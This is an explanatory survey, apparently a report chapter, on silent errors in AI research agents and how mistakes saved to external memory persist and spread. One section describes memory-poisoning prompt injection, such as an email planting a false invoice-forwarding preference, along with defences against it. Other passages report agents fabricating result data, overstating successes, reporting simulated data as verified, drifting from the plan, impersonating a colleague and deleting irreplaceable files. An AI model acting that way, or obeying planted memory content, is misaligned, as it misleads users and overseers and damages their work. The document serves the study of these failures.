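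Flaws in the benchmark may explain some of these shared failures. Mehta's bugs came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one OpenAI model often failed, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. If a test rejects a correct fix, several models can fail the same problem without making a mistake.

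Mehta also tried two instructions meant to prevent misreadings. Asking GPT-5 to explain the bug before editing raised its success rate from 44.4% to 46.0%. Asking it to write a failing test first gave a rate of 44.0%, although the number of bugs with five wrong fixes fell from 19 to 16.

Newer models still tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. For *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), physicists turned their own research projects into 56 tasks, and each model attempted every task three times. GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting passed 23.2% of runs. If its chance of success had been the same on every run, it would have passed at least once on about 55% of tasks, but it did so on only 30.4%. Extra attempts therefore helped less than the pass rate suggests. This doesn't show that the model gave the same wrong answer each time, since some tasks may just have been too hard.

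The same study describes a related problem inside a single run, which it calls circular self-verification. The agent checks its work with a method that depends on the same wrong assumption. In the sales task, the agent could check its total by adding up US sales month by month. If it used the same filter, it would get twelve zeros, which would add up to its original total.

### When the output looks wrong

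Sometimes code finishes without an error message but produces clearly suspicious output. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do in that situation by asking them to write code from scratch to reproduce the numbers in 30 published physics papers. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 78% for understanding the methods but 21% for the accuracy of its data. Its overall score was 34%, and no agent fully reproduced any paper.

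Small mistakes ruined whole results. In one task, the agent left out a factor of *i*, the square root of −1, and every value in a table became NaN. In another, it skipped a step that reorders data before a Fourier transform, which shifted a laser pulse by 500 femtoseconds, out of the period under study, and left intensities close to zero. In a third, the scripts ran to the end but produced no output.

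Qiu and colleagues found that the agents almost never worked backwards from such a result to find the cause, as a careful researcher would, for example by running the code on a simple case with a known answer. The agents usually accepted the output as valid, and in the worst cases filled the result files with made-up data.

Other errors were harder to detect. For a paper on nuclear structure, the agent replaced the full equations with a simpler model. The model's binding energies and nuclear radii were reasonably accurate, so a quick check of those would have missed the problem. But its single-particle energies were off by 6 to 14 MeV (million electronvolts), and the test allowed an error of only 0.5 MeV.

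Li and Ho found that models often identified a problem in the data but didn't change their analysis. One task used measurements of six fragments of a protein, two of which responded to a gene differently from the rest. GPT-5.5 corrected the measurements for laboratory artefacts and then averaged all six fragments. GPT-5.6 Sol compared the fragments' responses, left out the two that differed and averaged the other four, which was the correct method.

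Agents' tendency to deliver something even when no change is needed may add to the problem. In a separate test, Mehta fixed bugs and then gave agents the original bug reports. The agents should have changed nothing, but every model edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of runs.

### How far newer models have improved

*GeneBench-Pro* gives the clearest comparison over time, because successive models attempted the same 129 problems. The pass rate rose from 4.9% for GPT-5.2 to 12.0% for GPT-5.5 and 28.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Li and Ho excluded runs that ended in technical errors, so most of the remaining failures were probably finished analyses with wrong answers. If so, the share of wrong answers fell from about 95% to 71%.

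Progress has been faster on narrower tasks. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of coding problems, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *RECLAIM* (2026) notes that recent models have nearly reached the maximum score on a test of rerunning the code published with a paper. In its own results, the most common failures are also rarer in stronger agents.

Reproducing a paper without its code remains hard. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 93 papers from fields including chemistry, photonics and robotics, and reran every submission from scratch before grading it. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, fully reproduced only 13 papers (14%), and 71 were not fully reproduced by any agent. The rise from zero in *PRBench* to 14% does not measure progress, because *PRBench* used different papers and a stricter definition of success.

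The agents' main weakness is still that they can run an experiment without getting the right result. GPT-6 Astra scored 69.4% for execution but 52.8% for validation, which measures whether the results support the paper's claim. On one optics task, it scored 100% for execution and 41.9% for validation. Across all ten agents, 304 attempts scored at least 80% on both building the model and running it, but only 53 fully reproduced the paper.

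On *FrontierPhysics*, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 27.4% of runs. It got the numbers right in 45.8%, but many of those runs failed another requirement that the physicists considered essential to the science.

Some of the remaining failures are grading errors. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found that benchmark flaws accounted for 63% of the errors its experts audited on physics problems with a single correct answer. In *FrontierPhysics*, experts read all 168 runs by GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest setting and found that graders had wrongly failed nine. Correcting these raised the pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%, so about four in five runs still failed.

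## External memory and the ways it fails

When the agent in the sales task wrote "no US sales" in its notes file, its silent error became a *stored error*, a wrong result or conclusion saved to external memory. Unlike an error that exists only in the context window, a stored error remains after the session ends, often without the script or output that would expose it, and it can spread to later results.

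### What agents store

Research agents store several kinds of material, shown here with examples from the hospital task.

| Kind of memory | Example | What it can tell a later session | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw outputs and logs | The full 30,000 characters that the script printed | What the code reported | The harness keeps only part of them, or nobody reads them |
| Datasets and model files | The temperature file | Which numbers the analysis used | Other code changes the contents and keeps the name |
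| Reusable code | The script that fits the regression | How the agent calculated the estimate | A new task inherits the old bugs |
| Written findings | "Hot days raise admissions by 4.1%" | What the agent concluded | The note omits the uncertainty or the missing hospitals |
| Rules inferred from experience | "Hospital files give the day before the month" | What to do next time | The rule fails for some hospitals |

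The research agent in *Epi* (2026) keeps code, experimental files and notes from every line of work it tries, so researchers can inspect how a method developed. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), the agents that direct the research read a memory of findings, while the agent that writes the code reads a separate memory that describes the existing code. This split keeps each agent's context short, but an agent that sees only findings is probably less likely to notice that one of them came from a faulty script.

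### Records and conclusions

A *record* preserves what happened, such as a script, the data it read and the output it printed. A *conclusion* is what the agent inferred from that record, such as a finding or a rule. Anyone with the record can check the conclusion against it, but nobody can rebuild a lost record from the conclusion.

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, describe a ten-week project in which one agent ran about 100 experiments on the design of an image-recognition network. Before each experiment, the agent logged its reasons, the exact change and the computing budget. Afterwards it added the result and a short interpretation. When a change didn't help, the agent removed it from the code but left the entry in the log. Later in the project the agent also wrote a separate synthesis of what it had learned, and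 the researchers told it to read the whole log at the start of each session.

An agent can draw bad rules from even a well-kept log. Safdar and Saadeldin found that the agent they studied applied decisions from small experiments to larger ones, and they suggest retesting such decisions when the scale changes. Their study covers a single run, so it can't establish how much the log improved the research.

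A stored conclusion can also cause a decision without being evidence for it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' work, distinguishes the two. The note about 40 hospitals explains why the agent calculated the number of extra beds as it did, but the evidence for that number is a regression on 37 hospitals. Someone who traces the calculation back to the note has found its cause but still has to check whether the note is right.

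*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for keeping records. The researchers tested GPT-5.4 on 19 ARC-AGI puzzles it had already solved without any memory. In these puzzles, a solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. The researchers gave the model the correct solutions and had it write general lessons from them, revising the lessons after every puzzle. After ten rounds, its accuracy on the same 19 puzzles had fallen from 100% to 52.6%. Accuracy stayed at 100% when the model wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, so the damage came from the repeated rewriting. A larger test with 33 puzzles and ten repeats showed a smaller drop, from 58.5% to 38.5%.

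Zhang and colleagues identify several causes: the model merged lessons from puzzles that had little in common, left out the conditions under which a lesson held, or fitted its lessons too closely to a narrow set of examples. In the hospital task, the agent would leave out such a condition if it stored a date-format rule that holds for 37 hospitals as a rule for all hospitals.

Newer models had a similar problem when they managed their own memory. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% with it and was down to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 40% without memory to a peak of 58% and then down to 48%, still above where it started. Some of each decline may be chance, since the highest score in a series is usually followed by lower ones.

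Agents that kept the raw examples generally did about as well as, or better than, agents that wrote lessons. When agents could choose, they mostly kept the examples and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to turn everything into lessons. But raw records grow without limit, so an agent that works for months will eventually have to summarise some of them.

### What can go wrong at each step

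A memory entry can go wrong when the agent writes, summarises, retrieves or updates it. *HaluMem* (2025), a benchmark for memory systems, scores several of these stages separately, because a wrong final answer doesn't show which stage introduced the error.

When an agent writes to memory, it may store the less useful part of a result. In *Organon* (2026), a coordinating agent at first saved the last 2,000 characters of each worker agent's response. It switched to the first 6,000 after noticing that the endings contained less information than the opening summaries.

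Summarising stored information tends to remove exact numbers and exceptions first. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) gives the example of a summary stating that the cancer drug erlotinib is effective against several related proteins. The statement may be true, but it omits the doses that show which proteins the drug affects most.

Summaries also lose instructions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on rebuilding a program under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no wrapping the original in new code. On average, the first compaction summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth omitted about two, even though the summary prompt included an instruction to keep such constraints. Each summary drew on the previous one, so an omitted rule stayed lost. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average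 of 0.5 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions. The summaries lost 6% of users' feature requests, but 36% of their instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often infer from its files what it should build, but an instruction such as "don't change the original data" may exist only in the conversation. The health agency could therefore lose the instruction that would have protected its temperature file.

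These losses hardly affected the scores of the two models with the largest context windows, which could recover their progress by rereading their own files. Scores also did not improve when the harness saved the full text to disk before each compaction. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an agent still has all its instructions.

A stored fact is useful only if the harness finds it and the model uses it. The agent in *Organon* discovered several retrieval failures only through their effects on the workers. A failed memory search can also produce a false negative, as the filter did in the sales task.

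An agent can fail to update its memory correctly, either by leaving an outdated note in place or by replacing a correct one with something worse. Developers have tested how well agents correct findings much less than how well they accumulate them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, discusses two research systems, DeepScientist and EvoScientist, that build up findings over a long project. Neither has a test of how well it recovers when a finding turns out to be wrong.

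### Appending compared with overwriting

One way to protect correct notes is to forbid the agent to change them. *AMBER* (Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of memory in agents trained to carry out tasks on websites. With append-only memory, the agent adds a note at every step and all earlier notes remain. With overwritten memory, the agent rewrites the whole memory at every step, so a fact survives only if the agent copies it each time.

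In one task, both agents tried to empty a text field with a command that the test environment didn't support, and both recorded the resulting error. The append-only agent never used the command again and finished at step 9. The overwriting agent tried it again, then overwrote its note about the error, recording only that the field had been cleared. It issued the command eight times in all and finished at step 24.

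The overall differences were smaller than this example might suggest:

| | Overwritten memory | Append-only memory |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, smaller model (9 billion parameters) | 32.8% | 36.9% |
| Tasks completed, larger model (27 billion parameters) | 46.8% | 48.8% |
| Tasks completed in all five runs, smaller model | 15.7% | 20.5% |
| Average repeats of a rejected command | 1.95 | 1.29 |
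| Cases with six or more repeats | 15.4% | 3.3% |

For the larger model, the two-point gap is within the variation between runs. Better training data also raised the smaller model's score with overwritten memory to 35.6%, close to the append-only result. Savadikar and colleagues conclude that overwriting can work but is harder for a model to learn.

Append-only memory takes up more space than overwritten memory. By step 30 the agent's prompt contained about 7,400 tokens, compared with 4,000 for overwritten memory and 90,000 for the complete history. The tests ended at 30 steps, and a research agent working for days would accumulate far more notes. Taking good notes also requires training. Before training, the smaller model completed 34.2% of tasks with the complete history but only 21.8% when it had to rely on its own append-only notes.

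The append-only rule preserves wrong notes as well as right ones. In this design the agent writes each note after choosing an action but before seeing its result, so a note can't confirm that the action worked. In one run the agent had already liked a forum post but kept noting that it still needed to click the button. Both kinds of agent also sometimes invented entries. An agent can correct a wrong note only by adding a new one, which helps only if it reads both in later sessions.

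### Lost settings in four research projects

*AMBER* tested short web tasks. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes similar problems in four attempts to turn a machine-learning idea into a paper. Several agents shared a folder of files containing the idea, hypotheses, plan, code and results. Gemini 2.5 Pro did most of the planning and evaluation, and Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments.

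The plan specified settings for the experiments, but the coding agent often made up its own values instead of looking them up. The researchers then had trouble telling which conditions each experiment had used. They moved the settings into a separate file and mentioned it in every task prompt, which helped, although the agent still sometimes ignored written instructions. When writing the paper, the agent consulted recent results but not the early files, so its draft listed experiments without explaining why they had been run.

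The agents also drifted from the plan. One project was supposed to combine two published methods for planning in uncertain environments. Training was so slow that the agent hit time limits with only 1% of the steps done. It treated the long running time as an error to fix and rewrote the script to use a simpler standard method, which no longer tested the original idea. Memory loss doesn't explain this well, since the plan was still in the folder.

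Stored summaries then made such problems harder to detect. The agent that evaluated the experiments relied on reports from the previous stage instead of the raw logs, and it claimed successes that the logs didn't support. Trehan and Chopra recommend evaluating the original outputs. They also had the coding agent write a log at the end of every session and told it never to delete, overwrite or summarise earlier entries. The logs helped, but the growing number of files became a problem too.

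Three of the four attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper accepted at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors. Trehan and Chopra list drift from the plan as a main problem in all three failures, but memory as a main problem only in the successful attempt. Their evidence suggests that lost settings made the work confusing and inconsistent, but does not show that the losses caused a project to fail. The study is small and used models from 2025.

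### When the memory system stops working

So far, the memory system itself has worked, and the trouble has come from what agents put into it or failed to use. Helwig (2026), in *Memory as Infrastructure*, reports what happened to one such system in daily use. He had worked with Claude Code on a single simulation project since January 2026, and after eight months the project had 633,446 lines of code. He groups the failures into four kinds:

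- **Knowledge loss:** compaction kept the plan but dropped the reasons for it.
- **Repeated work:** three sessions in a row proposed building a component that already existed, although its design documents were in the context window each time.
- **Context degradation:** the harness inserted so many irrelevant notes that the reader learned to skip them.
- **Silent memory death:** part of the memory system stopped working and everyone went on trusting it.

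Silent memory death can happen because a broken memory system can still return results. Suppose the program that adds new notes to the search index crashes in March. Searches in April will still find plenty of notes from January and February, so the agent has no obvious reason to suspect that newer ones are missing.

Backups can fail unnoticed too. Helwig's system searches by meaning, using a model that turns each text into a list of numbers. He had configured a backup model in case the main one was unavailable. The index needed lists of 1,024 numbers and the backup produced lists of 768, so the backup could never have worked. It only added a long delay whenever the main model failed.

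In July, Helwig added two safeguards. Each small program that serves the memory now records that it has run, so a missing entry shows that the program has stopped. At the start of every session, eleven checks test the system and print one line that either confirms that the system is working or lists what to repair. Between 2 July and 30 August the programs ran 78,933 times and recorded 85 failures, 84 of them in the first three weeks.

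Helwig describes none of the 85 as silent, but a program that crashes before making its entry leaves no record of the failure. There are also no comparable figures for the first six months. The eleven checks test whether the memory is running, not whether its contents are true, so a note about "all 40 hospitals" would pass them all.

For the contents, Helwig relies on a ranking of sources. Running code and live output come first, then facts established in the current session, then documents and stored notes, and finally what the model learned in training. An agent following this ranking would open heat.csv, or rerun the script, before using the 4.1% from its notes.

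The study covers one project and has no period without the memory system for comparison. Helwig also judged his own system, with help from the agent that uses it. He has published a plan for switching off parts of the system for two weeks at a time, which would show more clearly what each part contributes.

### False content from outsiders

An agent may also store something that an outsider wrote to mislead it. *Prompt injection* is text in a web page, email or file that a model treats as an instruction. Without external memory, its effect normally ends with the session. If the agent saves the instruction, the harness can load it into a new context window weeks later. The original page is no longer in context, so the instruction may look like the user's preference or a fact the agent established itself.

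*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email falsely stating that the user wants invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent that stores this statement as a preference might leak every invoice from then on, whereas an agent without memory might leak just one.

Unlike someone who makes an honest error, an outsider who plants false content chooses it for its effect and can make it look ordinary. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), agents often store such content because it resembles a valid fact, policy or past experience, so filters that look for suspicious commands miss it. Even if the agent analysed all 40 hospitals correctly, it could still reach a wrong conclusion because a web page had led it to exclude a year of data.

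Yang and colleagues measured how long one planted instruction kept its influence. They placed it in the result of a single tool call, then let an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna continue with ordinary office tasks. They tested five memory systems, with 93 runs each:

| Memory system | Runs that stored the instruction | Later tasks in which the system retrieved it | Runs in which the agent later acted on it |
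|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.8% | 86.2% | 38.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

Most of the difference arose after storage. In one run, Graphiti stored the instruction word for word but left it out of the facts it later returned to the agent. Mem0 probably stored the instruction less often because it extracts selected facts from each session and discards the rest. Lossy processing can therefore remove harmful details as well as useful ones, though it removes the harmful ones only by chance.

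The planted content also spread within memory. When an agent acted on the instruction, its notes about that session could repeat the instruction. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five systems, so deleting the original entry may not remove the instruction from memory.

The effect was weaker when memory already held many harmless conversations. The systems retrieved the instruction less often, and agents acted on it in at most 5.3% of later tasks. Letta changed the most. In long runs that began with an empty memory, its agents followed the instruction in about 15% of tasks, even after more than 30 sessions, but they never followed it when the harmless conversations were already in memory.

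These figures don't show how often outsiders mislead agents in practice, because the researchers tested no defences and made sure every agent encountered the instruction. The tasks involved email, travel, banking and workplace chat, so the rates for research agents could be quite different.

### Checking where an entry came from

A filter that examines only the content of an entry can miss false statements, because they can look exactly like true ones. *SMSR* (2026) presents a proof that, under certain assumptions about how memory search works, no fixed filter of this kind can guarantee protection against an attacker who adapts to it. *MemPoison* (2026) points out that a filter applied when the agent writes an entry has no information about which other entries the harness will later retrieve with it, and entries that look harmless separately may be harmful together.

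Many defences therefore check where a proposed memory entry came from. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a program that sorts proposed entries into seven classes by origin. It accepts five, including explicit statements by the user and verified tool results, and rejects the model's unsupported statements and untrusted text from tools or the web. Each accepted entry needs a cryptographic signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The database also blocks later changes to accepted entries. In Maxwell's test, the program accepted all 200 authorised entries and blocked all 100 unauthorised ones, of which 50 were statements by the model and 50 had forged signatures.

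Such a check could also stop some honest errors. The program should reject the claim about "all 40 hospitals", which no tool output supported, if the harness labels the claim's source correctly.

A research agent needs to remember what it reads, so rejecting all outside material would make it much less useful. Some systems therefore store this material but restrict its influence. *MemLineage* (2026) records each entry's source and the earlier entries it came from, and blocks sensitive actions that depend too strongly on outside material. This addresses the copies that Yang and colleagues found, because a new note inherits the history of the old one.

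*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) describes a limit on trust:

trust in an entry = the lower of (trust in its source, confidence in its content)

If a website has a trust level of 0.2, a statement on it can't count for more than 0.2, however convincing it sounds. In a simulation, four trusted observations established a fact, and an attacker then added up to 50 false ones. The attack never succeeded with this limit in place, and always succeeded when the system trusted all sources equally. But the simulation gave every source its correct trust level, which a real system has to work out. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) notes that its own defence similarly assumes an attacker can't raise the trust level of an entry.

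A valid signature shows who wrote an entry, but not whether the entry is true. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) notes that an attacker who takes over a component with write permission can produce false entries with valid signatures. Maxwell also acknowledges that his program will sign a false result if a tool returns one.

Counting independent sources doesn't fully solve this, because several websites may carry copies of one false report. Maxwell's program merges near-identical pages before counting them. It merged all the copies when about 15% of the wording differed, 40% of the groups when about 30% differed, and none when about 45% differed.

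Maxwell's protection depends on every tool call passing through his program, but an agent with unrestricted execution can bypass that program by using the command line directly. If the agent's code can write to the notes file, it can store claims unchecked. To prevent this, the memory and the signing key would have to be outside the sandbox, and only the harness could be allowed to add entries. Even then, the zero from the sales task would be accepted as a verified tool result, because the script did print it.

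## How one stored error affects later results

If the sales company asks for next year's marketing budget, its agent can read "no US sales" in the notes file and leave the United States out. This is *direct reuse*, in which a later step reads a wrong entry and relies on it. A stored error can also affect results when no later step reads the original entry, because memory also contains work that relied on it.

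### Reuse and reproduction

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this second route *error reproduction* in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. A wrong rule shapes what an agent does, the harness stores a record of that work, and the agent later infers the same rule again from that record.

Suppose a few hospitals left the admissions count blank on days when they failed to report, and the agent mistakenly stores the rule that a blank means no admissions. Its next ten scripts replace blanks with zeros. Later the agent reads those scripts to write a guide to the data. It repeats the rule in the guide because all ten scripts treat blanks the same way and ran without an error.

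Deleting the original note at this point does not remove the error, because the guide and the ten scripts still contain the rule. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou describe this in terms of a rule's *descendants*, the rules that an agent derived from work done under it, over one or more generations. Deleting a rule leaves its descendants in memory unless they are deleted too, and it doesn't change the stored trajectories. Someone has to find the descendants by reading unless the harness recorded which rules the agent had in its context during each run.

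For a reproduced error to enter memory, three things have to happen:

chance = q × α × η

The chance that a bad rule leads the agent to store another bad rule is q × α × η. Here q is the chance that the agent derives a new rule from work done under the bad one, α is the chance that the new rule is then also bad, and η is the chance that the memory system accepts it. With invented values of 50%, 40% and 90%, the product is 18%. A cleanup can prevent this by reducing any of the three to zero, for instance by never deriving rules from affected records. The formula covers one new rule at a time, so it doesn't show that errors multiply over the long run.

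The evidence on how often one stored error produces another is weak. The researchers flagged a stored rule as harmful if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on other tasks. In most of the six settings they examined, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, and the largest gap was 55 percentage points. Hard tasks could produce the same pattern, because an agent fails more often on them whichever rules it retrieves. The group sizes behind these percentages are also missing, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to chance.

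### One wrong constant and 20 results

Suppose the health agency's region has 4.2 million residents, and the agent swaps two digits and saves 2.4 million. It uses the figure to calculate five admission rates per 100,000 residents, for conditions such as asthma and heatstroke, and every rate comes out 75% too high. The agent then uses each rate to produce a forecast, a cost estimate and a staffing plan. Correcting the population figure means recomputing 5 + 15 = 20 results. If each of the last 15 is used to produce another three, the total is 65.

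Some of the 20 may be right. For example, the error cancels in a staffing plan that multiplies the rate by the same stored population. But the agency has to recompute the plan to find that out.

Repeated use could expose the error. If each of the 20 uses had a 10% chance of exposing it, independently of the others, the probability that it would remain undetected after all of them would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

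All the uses share the wrong constant, though, so they are not independent. If the agent checks the asthma rate by multiplying it by the stored population, it gets back the correct number of admissions and the check passes. Comparing the five rates with one another doesn't help either, because all five are too high by the same factor. Only information from elsewhere, such as a published national rate, can reveal the error. If two of the 20 uses bring in such information, and each has a 10% chance of revealing the error, the chance that it goes undetected is 0.9², or 81%. If none of them do, it is certain to go undetected.

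An average detection rate can hide how many stored errors persist. If each use has a 10% chance of exposing any given error, about 12% of errors survive 20 uses. Suppose instead that no use can expose half of the errors, while each use has a 20% chance of exposing any of the others. The average chance is still 10% per use, but about 51% of errors survive 20 uses.

### Inherited errors in a long data analysis

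*LongDS-Bench* tests how errors build up when each answer depends on earlier ones. Its developers turned public notebooks from the data-science site Kaggle into 68 analyses with 2,225 questions, or about 33 per analysis. The agent answers each analysis's questions in order in one session, and its tables and variables stay available throughout. A question may change a definition permanently, try an alternative once, or return to an earlier version. On average, the earliest question that a new one depends on is 11.3 questions back.

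The best of five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 48.5% of questions correctly. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first tenth of an analysis and the last.

Codex then sorted 3,207 wrong answers by cause. The largest category was the *cascade error*, in which the agent handles the current question correctly but starts from a wrong earlier result. Two related categories were losing track of an earlier rule and using the wrong version of the analysis. Together, the three categories made up 52% to 69% of each model's errors, with GPT-5.4 the lowest and Kimi K2.6 the highest. People who labelled 200 of the errors without seeing Codex's labels chose the same category in 81.5% of cases.

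Because later answers can depend on earlier ones, the benchmark can count one mistake many times. If the agent gets a definition wrong at question 3 and ten later questions use it, eleven answers are wrong. Some of the decline in accuracy, however, occurs because later questions are harder, since only they can ask the agent to return to an earlier version. Averaged over the models, accuracy was 44.4% on questions that introduced something new and 22.2% on questions that required returning to an earlier version.

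Agents also took an average of 4.3 fewer steps per question late in a session than early on. The developers suggest that agents come to rely on what they have already built and check it less. Some of the drop may be harmless, since an agent that has already loaded and cleaned its data has less left to do.

One possible remedy is to clear everything the code has built and make the agent start again from the conversation. The developers tried this once per analysis with GPT-5.4. The reset slightly improved later answers in analyses that had been going badly or moderately well, but made them much worse in analyses that had been going well. They conclude that a reset removes both wrong and useful tables.

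That explanation is plausible, but chance could produce the same pattern. The developers grouped the analyses by their score without a reset, then measured how much the scores changed with one. An analysis that scored low partly through bad luck will tend to score higher on any second attempt, and one that scored high partly through good luck will tend to score lower. Running the analyses again without a reset would show how much of the change is due to chance. The reset also left the conversation in place, including the agent's earlier wrong answers, so the agent could still carry errors over from them.

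A better harness seems to help. On a sample of 12 analyses, GPT-5.4 scored 65.6% in Codex with high reasoning effort and 57.0% in the main test's simpler harness.

### How often agents recover

In *LongDS-Bench*, the agent gets the next question whether or not its last answer was right. An agent working towards a single goal has more chances to notice and fix a mistake. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents do so in 2,518 runs in which they repaired software, operated a computer through a terminal or analysed biological data.

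Two annotators separately marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled their disagreements. The first mistake was the earliest step that was wrong given the evidence available at the time and led away from a solution. An agent counted as having recovered if it still solved the task.

Agents recovered in 30.5% of the runs that contained a first mistake. A language model judged that in 38.5% of those runs, the agents never acknowledged the mistake in their later reasoning. When agents noticed the mistake, an error message had usually prompted them. They caught it without such a prompt in only about one run in seven.

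One wrong step also made the next far more likely to be wrong:

| | Software repair | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Recovery when the agent noticed its mistake | 76% | 18% |
| Recovery when it did not notice | 76% | 16% |

After a wrong step, the next step was about 14 times more likely to be wrong in software repair and 11 times more likely in computer use. These ratios probably overstate how much one error causes another. Wrong steps would cluster even if each were a separate mistake, because a hard task or a weak model produces many of them in the same run. A second measurement gives more direct evidence that earlier errors cause later ones. The judging model classified each mistake as new or as a consequence of an earlier one, and the share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the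 first third of a run to 39% in the last third.

Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, were the most common mistakes, at 45% of the total, but they made up only 24% of first mistakes. Errors of reasoning and planning made up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first ones. Someone who fixes the most frequent errors in a log may therefore be treating the consequences of a wrong assumption made much earlier.

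Noticing a mistake made almost no difference to recovery. Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap between software repair and computer use to feedback. In software repair, a failing test can reveal a mistake that the agent's own reasoning missed, and a passing test can confirm the fix. Their data don't rule out that the computer-use tasks were simply harder. If feedback is the reason, a research agent would have a harder time recovering from a silent error, because no failure in its environment would reveal it. The study included only 102 runs of biological analysis, too few to settle the matter.

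These figures don't describe the about 43% of failed runs that went wrong gradually, with no single decisive mistake. Most runs came from models released in 2025, and newer models may recover more often. Runs in the two larger groups averaged about 30 steps, far fewer than in a research project lasting days. An agent that starts a new session with only a wrong note to go on would have less evidence to help it recover than these agents had.

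An agent can also complete its task after causing serious damage. In one run, an agent building a software project ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Weeks of computation were lost. The project passed its test, and the benchmark scored the run as solved. If anyone had already saved a conclusion from that experiment, they could no longer check it against the data.

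Only between 3 and 14 of about 1,150 solved runs included an irreversible destructive action, depending on which model judged the logs. Unsafe actions are also easy to miss. One judge found 65 across all the runs, and the step-by-step labels had marked 54% of them as correct.

### Contrary evidence that nobody used

An agent can fail to correct an error because it lacks the information it needs, or because it has that information and doesn't use it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a study from Villanova University, tried to separate these causes in 95 failed runs. The runs came from public collections and involved several agents working together, mostly to answer questions that required web research.

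A fresh copy of Claude read each run from start to finish and recorded where the error began, how it spread, whether anything contradicted it and what might have stopped it. The researchers have not yet compared these annotations with human ones.

Errors usually began early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run in the larger of the two collections. In 71 of the 95 runs, the first error was in the agent's picture of the task, such as a plan, a list of facts or a belief about what a web page contained. In 40 runs the agent made a bad decision despite having adequate information, in 25 it made something up, and in 10 it misread or dropped something it had seen. The agent later reused the faulty material in 74 runs.

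People had marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs. Claude placed the origin of the error within one step of that mistake in 59% of these runs, and before it in 37 runs. In most of those 37, the plan or the list of facts already contained the wrong assumption, and the decisive step only acted on it.

In 68 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven of those runs. In 41, an agent had the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.

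The sample contains only failed runs, so seven out of 68 probably underestimates how often agents use contrary evidence in general. An agent that notices a contradiction and fixes the error will often succeed, which keeps its run out of the sample. The result does show that missing information was not the main obstacle in these failures.

Here too, noticing a problem was not enough to correct it. An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs, and agents responded to trouble in 34, usually by retrying or making a new plan. Only four responses removed part of the wrong material, and none removed all of it. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief behind the old plan, so the same loop returned in another form.

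Claude judged that returning the agent to a checkpoint from just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the description of the task or the rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would have repeated it. In some of these, a managing agent had passed its team a garbled version of the question, and restoring a team member would not have corrected it. In the remaining four, the error had reached material shared between agents, which restoring one agent's state would not have reverted.

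Restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint also leaves its effects on other systems in place. Wang, Wen and colleagues give an example from outside their sample. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was stored. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring a checkpoint could remove the agent's false belief that Alex had received the question, but the account would keep its new name. Rollback systems that also cover files and databases can undo more.

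Claude also listed which controls would have addressed each error. It most often listed a separate judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored, in 70 runs, followed by a fixed statement of the task and its limits, in 64. It listed checking beliefs against the actual files or web pages for 41 errors, and recording the source of every stored fact for 36. These are a model's opinions about finished runs, and nobody has rerun the agents with the controls in place.

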